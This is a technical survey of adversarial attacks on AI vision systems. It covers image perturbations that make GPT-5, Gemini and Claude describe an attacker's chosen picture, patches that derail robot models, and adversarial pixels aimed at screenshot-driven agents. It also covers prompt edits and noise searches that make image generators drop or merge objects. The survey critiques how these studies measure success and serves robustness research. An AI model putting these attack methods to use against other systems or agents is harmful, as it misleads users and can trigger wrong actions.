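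An attacker can put these questions to the commercial model itself, which costs about 15 to 21 cents per picture, or to an open model. When the open model Qwen3-VL answered the questions, VISTA succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Questioning the commercial model raised these rates by four to six percentage points, but the test used only 100 pairs of pictures, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

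The table gives success rates in percent at two budgets. The VISTA figures come from the version that questions the commercial model.

| Attack | Model | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | GPT-5 | 82.0 | 97.0 |
| VISTA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.0 | 85.0 |
| VISTA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| O-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 77.2 |
| O-Attack | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| O-Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 81.6 |
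| O-Attack | Qwen 3.5 | 59.0 | 83.2 |
| O-Attack | Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 79.7 |

The high rates depend on fairly large pixel changes. A limit of 16/255 is about 6% of the full range, and changes of that size can appear as a faint texture in smooth areas such as sky. At a limit of 4/255, VISTA's rate fell to 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results don't support the idea that an invisible change can make any commercial model describe whatever an attacker chooses.

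### How the studies judge success

In both studies, the commercial model describes the altered picture and the target picture separately. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count a score of at least 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues require more than 0.5. On Nie and colleagues' scale, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean that the two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content.

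VISTA's success rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised it from 0.3 to 0.5, the rate fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5, from 85% to 59% on Gemini and from 70% to 31% on Claude. At 0.7, the rates were 45%, 40% and 11%. But when three people judged 300 responses without knowing the automatic verdicts, their majority decision agreed with the 0.3 threshold in 93.7% of cases, which supports using it. They apparently accepted descriptions that matched the target only loosely. A separate keyword test also suggests that the matches were loose. GPT-5's descriptions included at least one of three target keywords in 91% of cases, but all three in only 22%.

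Some successful attacks leave traces of the original picture. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat to make models describe it as sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Given another altered picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a duck but called the image surreal and composite.

Chance matches are rare. Two weaker attacks with the same 16/255 budget succeeded in only 2.1% and 0.6% of cases on average across ten commercial models. The success rates leave out descriptions that fit neither picture, so they may understate how often the altered pictures led to a wrong description.

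The two studies report very different success rates for an older attack, M-Attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a 16/255 budget, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9%, while Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% despite using a stricter threshold. The studies used different pairs of pictures and may have run M-Attack with different encoders, but neither study explains the gap. VISTA's most striking result is its large lead over earlier attacks on Claude, but that lead is much smaller if those attacks work as well as Nie and colleagues found.

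Asking a model to reason for longer has made little difference. GPT-5.5's descriptions matched the target in 64% of O-Attack's cases without reasoning and 70% at high reasoning effort. For VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 64% in the normal mode and 60% with extended thinking. The model reasons after the encoder has processed the picture, so reasoning can help only if the altered embeddings still contain signs of the original scene.

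### Unknown questions and new versions

NVIDIA built its attack for one question, and a different question could produce a different answer. Attacks on image encoders are less sensitive to wording because they alter the picture's embeddings before the language model combines them with the question. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy worded their request for a description in four ways, and VISTA's success rate on each model varied by at most three percentage points.

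Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models specific questions about the original pictures. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean pictures to 16.1% on altered ones, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%. The attacker didn't need to know the questions in advance, because a model that mistakes the original scene for a market will get most questions about that scene wrong. However, accuracy was already low on clean pictures, where two of the six models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

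Old attacks can be less effective on new versions of a model. M-Attack had success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the paper that introduced it, but Nie and colleagues measured only 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Different thresholds may explain part of the drop. O-Attack, which uses a better search, reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 with the same three encoders, so any protection the newer version gained against M-Attack mostly failed against O-Attack. Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result from one version to others in the same family.

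### Compression and resizing

Websites and apps often compress or resize a picture before a model receives it, which could destroy a faint pattern. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this with 50 altered pictures. Without compression or resizing, VISTA succeeded in 94% of cases on GPT-5. JPEG compression at three quality levels left the rate between 90% and 96%, and enlarging the pictures left it at 94% or 96%. One picture accounts for two percentage points, so these differences are probably due to chance.

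Smoothing had a larger effect. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, lowered the rate to 64%, and averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 56%. Adding random noise lowered it to 68%. Enlarging a picture preserves the pattern, whereas averaging blurs it, so shrinking a large picture might also weaken an attack, but the tests don't cover that case. They also don't show how often smoothing restored a correct description, because a response can stop matching the target and still be wrong.

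The researchers also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the public websites for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and 92% of the attacks succeeded. In their main experiment, the same version of VISTA averaged 79% across these models. They did not explain how they chose the 100 pictures, so 92% may not be a typical rate. Still, the result shows that ordinary uploading often leaves the perturbation intact.

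### Cameras and screenshots

An attack through a camera is harder because the attacker can't set each pixel directly. The camera adds noise, and the lighting, angle and distance vary. Attackers usually change only part of the scene, for example with a printed patch, and let that part look conspicuous.

NVIDIA built such a patch on a white square in the traffic-light picture. It worked in the digital image, but the researchers considered it too brittle to succeed as a real sticker, since it would have to line up with the pixels exactly. A common remedy is to optimise the average loss over many random changes $T$ in position, rotation, brightness and noise:

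$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta))\big].$$

The resulting patch has to work under many conditions, so it depends less on any one of them. NVIDIA recommends this method but gives no results for it.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang et al. placed a small, colourful patch in the view of a robot's camera. The models they attacked turn pictures and written instructions into movements, so misreading the scene can directly cause a wrong action. In simulation, the attacks reduced robots' task completion rate by up to 100%. That is the worst result across a set of tasks, and it doesn't show how often a printed patch would stop a robot outside the simulator.

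Screenshots avoid most of the difficulties that cameras create for an attacker. A program that operates a computer from screenshots may receive an advertisement's pixels exactly as the advertiser supplied them, with no change in angle or lighting. If nobody is watching the screen, the attacker also doesn't need to keep the alteration faint.

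## Prompt changes that make image generators drop, merge or replace objects

A single ordinary word added to a prompt can make an image generator leave out the object the user asked for. Two research groups built programs that search for such words. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, altered prompts until a classifier no longer recognised the requested object in the picture. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, looked for readable prompts that a generator draws wrongly and for starting noise that spoils the image. Both groups worked mainly on Stable Diffusion, and Liu and colleagues also tested two other generators, GLIDE and DeepFloyd.

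### Choosing words by gradient

Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), a method by Du and colleagues, replaces words in a prompt or adds new ones. A mask protects the noun that names the requested object, so the program can't delete it. ATM can use mixtures of words during its search, whereas HotFlip estimates the effect of swapping one word for another.

For each position $k$ in the prompt, ATM stores a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

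$$w_{k,i} = \frac{e^{(\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau}}.$$

This formula is the Gumbel-Softmax. The $g_{k,i}$ are fresh random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, and they make the search try different words. The generator then receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, $\sum_i w_{k,i}E_i$. This average seldom matches the embedding of a real word, but it changes smoothly with the scores, so the program can calculate a gradient.

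The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the words blend. Without the random numbers, three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first word has a weight of 0.99995, so the mixture is almost entirely that word.

After the generator has drawn a picture $\tilde x$, a CLIP classifier scores it against the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The search lowers the loss

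$$\ell = \max\Big(0,\; h_y(\tilde x) - \max_{i\neq y} h_i(\tilde x) + \kappa\Big),$$

where $h_y$ is the score for the requested object. The loss reaches zero only when some other class leads by at least $\kappa$, which Du and colleagues set to 30.

ATM adds two penalties to keep the search from turning the prompt into a string of unrelated words. One rises when a language model assigns the chosen words a low probability given the words before them, which keeps the prompt fluent. The other rises as the new prompt's words differ more in meaning from the original ones. After 100 search steps, ATM draws up to 100 prompts from the learned scores and keeps those whose pictures CLIP labels wrongly.

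Du and colleagues tested short prompts ("A photo of a" plus a class name) and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and altered prompts.

| Prompts | Edits | Success (%) | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2 | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1 | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4 | 0.94 |
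| Long | ATM | 81.2 | 0.84 |

On short prompts, the search beat random edits by only 12 percentage points, probably because almost any change matters in a prompt of five or six words. It beat them by 40 points on long prompts, but there the random edits also changed the prompts less, with a similarity of 0.94 to the originals. Removing the two penalties raised ATM's success rate on long prompts to 91.3% but lowered the similarity to 0.37.

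These success rates probably overstate how often the generator failed. The same CLIP classifier guided the search and scored the results, so the search may have selected some prompts whose pictures were correct but mislabelled. Du and colleagues don't report how often CLIP mislabelled pictures from the unaltered prompts, and ImageNet contains many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog. CLIP also gives each picture only one label, so when ATM adds a second object to the prompt and the generator correctly draws both, the attack counts as a success if CLIP labels the picture as the new object.

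### Four patterns

Du and colleagues sorted the altered prompts into four patterns and proposed an explanation for each. The first is that objects take shape at different speeds. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the generator drew a peafowl and no mountain. To rule out the influence of the surrounding words, the researchers encoded a short mountain prompt and a short peafowl prompt separately and joined the embeddings. The resulting image showed almost nothing of the mountain.

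They measured speed with $s(t)$, a standard score for the structural similarity between the picture at step $t$ and the finished picture. Since the steps count down to zero, the speed is roughly

$$v(t) \approx s(t)-s(t+1).$$

Du and colleagues generated pictures of 1,000 objects from the same initial noise and found that the objects took shape at widely varying speeds. They conclude that when a prompt names two objects, the one that forms faster sets the outline and the slower one never appears. This is plausible, but they measured only the differences in speed, not how often the faster object appears in place of the slower one.

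The second pattern is merging, which happens when two objects have similar outlines. For "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather", Stable Diffusion drew a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test their explanation, the researchers started with the salmon prompt and switched to a feather prompt at step 42, after only a few of the 50 steps. The generator turned the salmon's outline into a feather, and the result closely resembled the merged picture. When they switched to "magician" instead, nothing like a magician appeared. This is better evidence than the speed measurements because the researchers changed the prompt partway through and saw the predicted effect.

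In the third pattern, adding a word to the prompt brings out another meaning of a word already there. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a baseball bat. A heat map of the word's influence linked "bat" to the stick-like object, so the generator had still used the word. Adding "and a traitor" to a request for a warthog produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft. Warthog is also the nickname of an American attack aircraft.

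The fourth pattern concerns word order. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. These edits differ in meaning as well as position, so Du and colleagues also asked for a cat, a pistol and clogs in every possible order. The order affected which objects appeared.

Some of ATM's prompts also worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, two commercial generators whose weights were secret. Du and colleagues show example pictures from both but no success rates, so it is unclear how well the prompts transfer.

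### Readable prompts that remove the cat

Liu and colleagues wanted prompts that people would find natural. Their method, SAGE, starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" and asks the language model LLaMA for at least 100 words that could come next. It then appends two adjustable embeddings to the phrase and changes them by projected gradient descent. In essence, it looks for

$$\min_{e_1,e_2}\;\sum_{i=1}^{q} P_i\big(G(z,e_1,e_2)\big)+\lambda\,d(e_1,c).$$

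Here $G$ is the generator, $z$ the initial noise, and $P_i$ the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the picture containing a cat. The last term keeps the first embedding close to the nearest proposed word, $c$. The second embedding stands for whatever might follow, because a word that is harmless by itself can lead to a harmful continuation. When the search ends, SAGE adds the proposed word closest to $e_1$ and repeats the process, up to ten times.

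Early versions of the search mostly found pictures that still contained the object but in which the classifiers failed to recognize it. Liu and colleagues therefore combined several classifiers with an object detector and added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects. In a test of 40 searches, the outline classifier raised the share of real failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

Three of seven human raters then scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. For 76.2% of the pictures, all three gave the same score or one differed by a single point. The raters also judged whether the prompts were natural.

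By these human judgements, SAGE found a failing prompt in 59.8% of its searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A simpler search, which tried every word LLaMA proposed and kept the most damaging one, succeeded in 6.4%. Both figures use a lenient threshold, counting a text search as successful if at least 10% of the pictures from a prompt failed. Liu and colleagues used 80% for searches over embeddings. They set a lower threshold for text because classifiers can't detect errors such as a wrong action or viewpoint, and because when the object is missing from a few of a prompt's pictures, many of the others often have errors too.

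Most of the prompts that SAGE found failed far more often than the threshold requires. On average, raters rejected 67.5% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced from these prompts. The threshold is more of a problem for GLIDE, because it drew unrelated pictures about half the time for five fragile categories, including umbrellas and basketballs, even without added words in the prompt.

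In the best-known example, the prompt "A photo of a cat and fish" usually gave good pictures, but changing "and" to "fighting" removed the cat from 97% of the pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 apparently interpreted "fighting fish" as the name of a real kind of fish and left out the cat. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make this mistake. Other verbs also affected the failure rate, which was 66% for "A cat chasing dogs" and 29% for "a cat playing with dogs".

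Human checks mattered most when the object was present but the picture was wrong. When asked for a photo of a cat drawing a flower, the generator produced a drawing of a cat and a flower. The automatic check found a failure in only 6% of these pictures because it detected a cat, while human raters rejected 95%. Liu and colleagues also report a wine bottle with a cat's head and, in response to "cat feet", fluffy human feet.

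The fixed opening "A photo of a" did not cause the failures. When SAGE could generate prompts without this opening, the search succeeded more often, in 75.2% of cases, and the raters rejected 77.1% of the resulting pictures.

### One embedding that overrides the prompt

SAGE can also leave out the language model and search for a single embedding to append to the prompt. Nobody could type such an embedding, so using it requires access to the generator's internals. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat and the added embedding always produces a car, whereas adding the word "car" usually produces both a cat and a car.

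The altered prompt had a higher CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546), yet every picture showed a car. One likely reason is that the similarity score uses one embedding for the whole prompt, whereas the denoiser receives a separate embedding for each token and can respond strongly to one of them.

The search for such embeddings succeeded in 87.5% of cases on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 84.2% on DeepFloyd, using the stricter 80% threshold and human checks. Randomly chosen embeddings never worked. Some of the embeddings SAGE found overrode many different prompts, much as Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers caused the same error across many texts.

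### Misspellings, look-alikes and sound-alikes

Ordinary users are more likely to misspell a word than to add one that a search has chosen. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tested three kinds of character change on Stable Diffusion. Their examples all start from "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky":

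| Kind of change | Altered words |
|---|---|
| Typing error | "rde", "skky" |
| Look-alike character | "rêd", "0n" |
| Sound-alike word | "read", "SKY" |

The search needs only the finished pictures. It first ranks the words by importance, removing each in turn and measuring how much the pictures change. It then tries five random changes to the top-ranked word, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. A ten-word prompt therefore needs ten shortened versions for the ranking and five altered versions for each word attacked, with a batch of pictures for every version.

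The program compares batches because two pictures from the same prompt already differ. One of the measures it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy. If $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the pictures from the altered prompt, $\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_N$ those from the original, and $k$ the similarity of two pictures, the squared discrepancy is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[k(x_i,x_j)+k(\bar x_i,\bar x_j)-2\,k(x_i,\bar x_j)\big].$$

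If the average similarity is 0.8 within each batch and 0.5 between them, the result is $0.8+0.8-1.0=0.6$. The result is zero if the pictures are as similar between batches as within them.

Gao and colleagues altered between none and all of the words in 50 prompts written by ChatGPT. The more words they altered, the less the pictures matched the original prompt. Zhuang and colleagues instead added five random characters to the end of their prompts, which had almost no effect. Unlike a misspelling, which can garble the word that names the object, the added characters leave every word intact.

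Some look-alike characters are harder to notice than "ê". A Cyrillic "о" looks the same as a Latin "o", but computers store them as different characters, so the tokeniser treats them differently. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) shows that such non-Latin characters can bring cultural stereotypes into a picture, because the generator has learned to associate a script with the places where people use it. The requested object may still be there, but the setting or the people around it can change in ways the user didn't ask for.

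### When the picture ought to change

In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues object that some of these edits change the prompt's meaning, so the picture should change too. They are objecting to the work of Gao and colleagues, whose search targets the most important words, such as "astronaut" and "horse". They would prefer to test slips in less important words, such as a zero in place of the letter O.

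Their objection is right about some of the edits. "A read ball" contains a real word with a different meaning, so it's unclear whether the user meant "red". But "skky" almost certainly means "sky". Users misspell important words too, so a test that leaves those words unedited would miss the errors most likely to spoil a picture. A better criterion is whether a reader would recover the intended word. *Robustness in Both Domains* comes close to this with its rule that an edit must not create a new English word, which would exclude "read" and allow "skky".

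The same objection applies more strongly to ATM, although Zhang and colleagues criticise its edits mainly for being easy to notice and uncommon in practice. One of ATM's altered prompts describes "a large, thin artichoke crab", so a generator that drew a crab would have followed its instructions. A pistol is a reasonable response to a prompt that replaces "footwear" with "pistol", and most people who read "a bat and a ball" would also think of baseball. The success rates of 91.1% and 81.2% include such cases as well as real failures, so they don't measure how often a generator fails when a change keeps the prompt's meaning.

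The merged salmon and feather are a real failure, however. The added words change the request, but the new prompt still asks for a salmon. The mountain that disappeared when Du and colleagues joined two separate prompts is a failure for the same reason. The test with a cat, a pistol and clogs also shows a real failure, because reordering a list doesn't change what should be in the picture.

The objection largely doesn't apply to the prompt results in SAGE, because raters compared each picture with the altered prompt rather than the original. A change of meaning alone therefore could not count as a failure. For example, a cat fighting fish is a different scene from a cat and fish, but the picture must still include a cat.

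### CLIP and larger text encoders

CLIP can often match a picture with its caption from the objects alone, without linking each adjective to its noun or identifying who is doing what. Liu and colleagues therefore compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses the much larger language model T5-XXL. The table shows the percentage of pictures that their raters rejected.

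| Source of difficulty | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Particular actions | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Noun and verb | 90.4 | 26.5 |
| Noun and adjective | 91.5 | 31.4 |
| Subject and object | 78.9 | 42.6 |
| Words with strong associations | 73.3 | 38.6 |

DeepFloyd did much better than Stable Diffusion when the difficulty was grammatical, as in the cat drawing a flower, but only slightly better when it was a particular action. Stable Diffusion tended to produce an attractive picture with an object missing, whereas about a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained every object but looked strange or distorted because of the action. In those cases the text encoder had probably represented the request correctly, but the denoiser couldn't draw it. DeepFloyd also interpreted "half a cat" more accurately, but often drew a floating cat's face.

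The comparison probably makes T5 look better than it is. When SAGE searched DeepFloyd directly, it found failing prompts in 52.1% of cases, not far below the 59.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The raters rejected 60.4% of the pictures from those DeepFloyd prompts. A better encoder removed some weaknesses, but the search found others. The two generators also differ in their denoisers and training, so the text encoder may not account for the whole gap.

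An experiment in *Robustness in Both Domains* isolates the encoder's effect better. The researchers searched for character edits that changed the embeddings of captions as much as possible, then generated pictures with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion that has two CLIP encoders. When they replaced the encoders with versions trained to resist such edits and left the denoiser unchanged, the pictures matched the original captions considerably better. So, at least for misspellings, much of the damage happens before the denoiser runs. *ProTIP* (2024), which presents a statistical method for verifying how often random errors change a picture, also attributes the effect of typing errors to weak text encoders.

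### Tests on newer generators

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test prompt changes on later generators, but none repeats the ATM or SAGE searches. *MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Du and colleagues' test of word order. It uses pairs of prompts with the same logical meaning, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat", and compares the two resulting pictures for missing objects, wrong positions and wrong numbers. The pictures did not match in 59% of pairs from Flux.dev, an open generator that uses T5 as well as CLIP, and in 71% of pairs from OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

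These rates don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording, because a generator that makes random mistakes would produce some pairs that disagree even from identical prompts. If every picture has the same independent chance $p$ of being wrong, and two wrong pictures never agree, the share of pairs that disagree is $1-(1-p)^2$. An error rate of 36% per picture would then explain the result for Flux.dev, and 46% would explain the result for DALL·E 3, even if word order had no effect. Some of the prompts are also hard for people to follow, because they combine several uses of "either", "or" and "otherwise" in one sentence.

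Counting is also difficult for image generators. Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 95.5% of pictures wrong when prompts involved numbers. *MMDT* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 and Flux clearly outperform other generators, but that all of them have trouble drawing the right number of objects. It also tested whether generators could draw specific words when the prompt contained distracting content. Flux got 60.4% right on average, and no other model reached 30%. The test used only the 500 prompts, out of 1,000, on which other generators did worst, so these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary prompts.

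*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests several image generators on prompts altered with typing errors, rewording and similar changes. It ranks Playground v2.5 as the most affected and Kolors as the least. But the ranking could be reversed, because the paper first defines a higher score as greater sensitivity to changes and then treats it as greater stability. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) compares ways of further training models including Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, but it doesn't measure how often altered prompts make them leave out an object.

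The most recent test, *Imag-Eval* (2026), examines the text that image generators draw inside pictures. This text deviated much further from what the prompt specified when the prompt contained typing errors. In 30% of cases, the generators replaced the specified misspelling with a different one.

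## Changes to the starting noise of an image generator

Given the same prompt and settings, an image generator can draw a requested object with one seed and leave it out with another, because the seed determines the initial noise.

The starting noise determines much of a picture's layout. At the first step the array contains only noise, but by chance some areas have slightly higher or lower values than others. The denoiser turns these differences into a rough outline, which later steps fill in. Du and colleagues' switch from a salmon prompt to a feather prompt showed that the outline forms early.

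Training may strengthen this dependence. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, point out that in a common implementation of Stable Diffusion 1.5, even the noisiest array contains the picture with a weight of about 0.07. Averaging many values makes this faint trace detectable. In pure noise, the average of the 4,096 values in one layer of the latent array is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A picture whose values average 1 would shift that average by 0.07. A denoiser can therefore learn to use such shifts as information about the picture, and then respond in the same way to shifts that arose by chance.

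### Searching the noise for failures

Liu and colleagues used their program SAGE, which also looks for prompts that generators draw wrongly, to search the initial noise. SAGE starts with an ordinary random array $z$ and looks for changes $d$ that make the generator fail when it starts from $z+d$. It uses projected gradient descent to make a group of classifiers less confident that the object is in the picture. The search runs for up to 500 rounds, each of which changes the values by at most 0.05. The step length is random, which helps keep the search from getting stuck. No value may end up more than 1 away from where it started.

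Projected gradient descent alone works badly here because the gradient passes back from the finished picture through every denoising step, and each step multiplies it by another factor. If each step shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 steps. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

SAGE avoids most of the journey with a shortcut. During the search, it also mixes the changes into the array at a later step, number 20 in the countdown to zero:

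$$z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d.$$

The gradient can reach $d$ from there without passing through the earlier steps. This shortcut would be useless if it altered the picture by itself, so Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pictures with and without it. The most probable label differed in only 0.02% of them. SAGE also removes the shortcut before generating the final picture, so any failure comes from the noise alone.

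The table compares SAGE with plain projected gradient descent. Its last column gives the share of successful searches in which the altered noise was a statistical outlier, meaning it was unlikely to have come from a Gaussian distribution.

| Generator | Search | Failures confirmed by people (%) | Outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Plain | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 80.7 | 12.7 |
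| DeepFloyd | Plain | 11.3 | 72.4 |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 74.6 | 14.1 |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 88.9 | 8.6 |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 85.0 | 7.4 |

When people checked the pictures, the success rates of both methods fell, and plain gradient descent's fell more. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 64.3% of its searches counted as successes based on the classifiers' output, but most of those pictures still contained the object and had been misclassified. SAGE's rate fell from 100% to 80.7%. If only confirmed failures from plausible noise count, plain gradient descent succeeded in 3.1% of searches and SAGE in about 70%.

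StyleGAN-XL is an older type of generator that produces an image in one pass, without denoising steps. Its high failure rate suggests that sensitivity to the starting array isn't limited to diffusion models.

### What small means for noise

SAGE could move each value in the starting noise by up to 1, which is a full standard deviation. Attacks on photographs usually allow changes of about 3% to 6% of the range of pixel values. The two limits are only loosely comparable, because a change to the noise doesn't have to be invisible, only plausible as a random draw.

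That requirement limits the changes more than the nominal budget does. The variance of the altered array is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z+d) = 1 + \mathrm{Var}(d) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,d).$$

If every value moved by 1 in a direction unrelated to the original noise, the variance would double from 1 to 2. Liu and colleagues set a variance threshold of 1.05. Unrelated changes stay below it only if their typical size is under about 0.22, but larger changes can stay below it if they partly cancel the original values. Plain gradient descent does not enforce this limit, which may be why three quarters of its successes were outliers.

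The other main check was the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a bell curve. At the chosen threshold, it rejects about 5% of genuine Gaussian arrays, so SAGE's outlier rates of 7% to 14% are not far above the rate for untouched noise. But the result doesn't depend on how the values are arranged. A noise array that passes would still pass if its values were sorted from lowest to highest into a smooth gradient. Some of the noise that SAGE counted as plausible could therefore contain patterns that real noise almost never has.

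### Distorted pictures and missing objects

The search found two kinds of failure. In one, the picture is so distorted that people can't recognise anything in it. When Liu and colleagues directed the search towards a particular label, both an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist corrupted pictures assigned that label to some distorted pictures with high confidence. One such picture was a white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians.

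Liu and colleagues then tested whether these failures were isolated points. Starting from a failing array, they gradually widened the range allowed for each value, and stopped when the array became an outlier or the failure disappeared. They found a connected region around each failing array in which any sample gave a similar distorted picture. The distortion persisted when they changed the prompt, so in these regions the noise alone can ruin the result.

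They argue that ordinary users could land in such a region, since its probability is greater than zero. That is true but weak, because a probability can be positive and still far too small to matter. Suppose a region lets each of 16,384 values fall anywhere in an interval that covers 99% of Gaussian draws. The chance that all of them do so at once is

$$0.99^{16{,}384} \approx 3\times10^{-72}.$$

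Better evidence is that Liu and colleagues also saw distorted pictures when they drew the noise at random, though they don't give a rate.

The other kind of failure is a natural-looking picture without the requested object, which often shows the background where that object would normally appear. To find these, SAGE used an extra classifier that rejects distorted pictures. Here Liu and colleagues did measure random sampling, with 25,000 pictures from a simple prompt for each of three generators:

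| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search success, judged by classifiers (%) | 32.0 | 41.5 | 96.5 |
| Normalised size of failure region | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Failures with random noise (%) | 2.7 | 9.2 | 50.5 |

The random failure rates come from five objects: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on 1,000 categories, ranked them by how quickly the search succeeded, and picked these five common ones from the fragile end of the list, so a typical object should fail less often. Even so, 2.7% is about one picture in 37, and a user who tries several seeds for an umbrella could easily see this failure without any attack. The generators with larger failure regions also failed more often at random, but three generators are too few to show a general rule.

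### Smooth changes on average

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, found that a generator's output changes gradually as the starting noise changes, although SAGE's results might suggest that it jumps about wildly. They took real pictures and ran a deterministic DDIM sampler backwards to find noise that would produce each one, a process called inversion. They then turned that noise towards a fresh random array by an angle $C$, which amounts to mixing the two in proportions of about $\cos(C)$ and $\sin(C)$. This keeps the result plausible as noise. For each picture, they generated 24 new pictures at each of eight angles between 0 and 0.9 radians and measured the average pixel distance from the original.

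This distance grew almost exactly in proportion to $\sin(C)$. A straight line explained 99.5% and 98.8% of the variance for two generators that work directly on pixels, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it explained 95.9% on faces and 94.7% on satellite pictures. Song and colleagues first adjusted for some pictures changing faster than others, so these figures measure how closely the relation follows a straight line, not whether all pictures change at the same rate.

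They also prove that a small enough change to the noise has an approximately linear effect. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, so the experiments are more informative than the proof. In the experiments, the relation still held at 0.9 radians, where the new noise is more than 60% as far from the old noise as an independent draw would be.

These results are compatible with SAGE's because Song and colleagues changed the noise in random directions, while SAGE searched for harmful ones. Suppose a failure region begins 5 units away in one particular direction. A random change that moves each of 16,384 values by about 0.22 has a total length of about 28, but it typically moves the array only about 0.22 units in that direction. To reach the region by chance, the change would have to move the array about 23 times as far in that direction as it typically does.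 A search can put the whole change into the harmful direction and reach the region with a change of length 5.

Averages also hide rare failures. If 999 pictures change by 10 units and one changes by 60, the average change is 10.05. Pixel distance doesn't show whether the requested object is still there, since removing a cat from a sofa may alter no more pixels than moving it to the other end.

### Noise that drifts away

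The method of changing the noise matters as much as the size of the change. Adding independent random numbers increases the array's norm (its length as a vector) on average. If each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance rises by 0.04 each time. After 25 rounds it has doubled from 1 to 2, and the norm is about 41% too large. The generator then starts from a kind of input that was absent from its training.

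Song and colleagues compared simple addition with their rotation, adjusting both until the new pictures were equally far from the original on average. On faces from a pixel-based generator, an automatic quality score was 45.88 with addition and 66.79 with rotation, where higher is better. Song and colleagues describe the pictures from addition as very noisy. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a smaller change, the scores were 48.91 and 49.66, so a modest departure from the starting noise's usual length doesn't always visibly harm the picture.

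Repeatedly adding noise is a particular risk for programs that evolve noise arrays over many generations. One such program, GIFTbench, makes test pictures for image classifiers. It splices noise arrays together, mutates them by adding noise, and keeps the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier. Splicing two independent Gaussian arrays at a fixed point preserves the distribution, but the changes from repeated mutation can accumulate.

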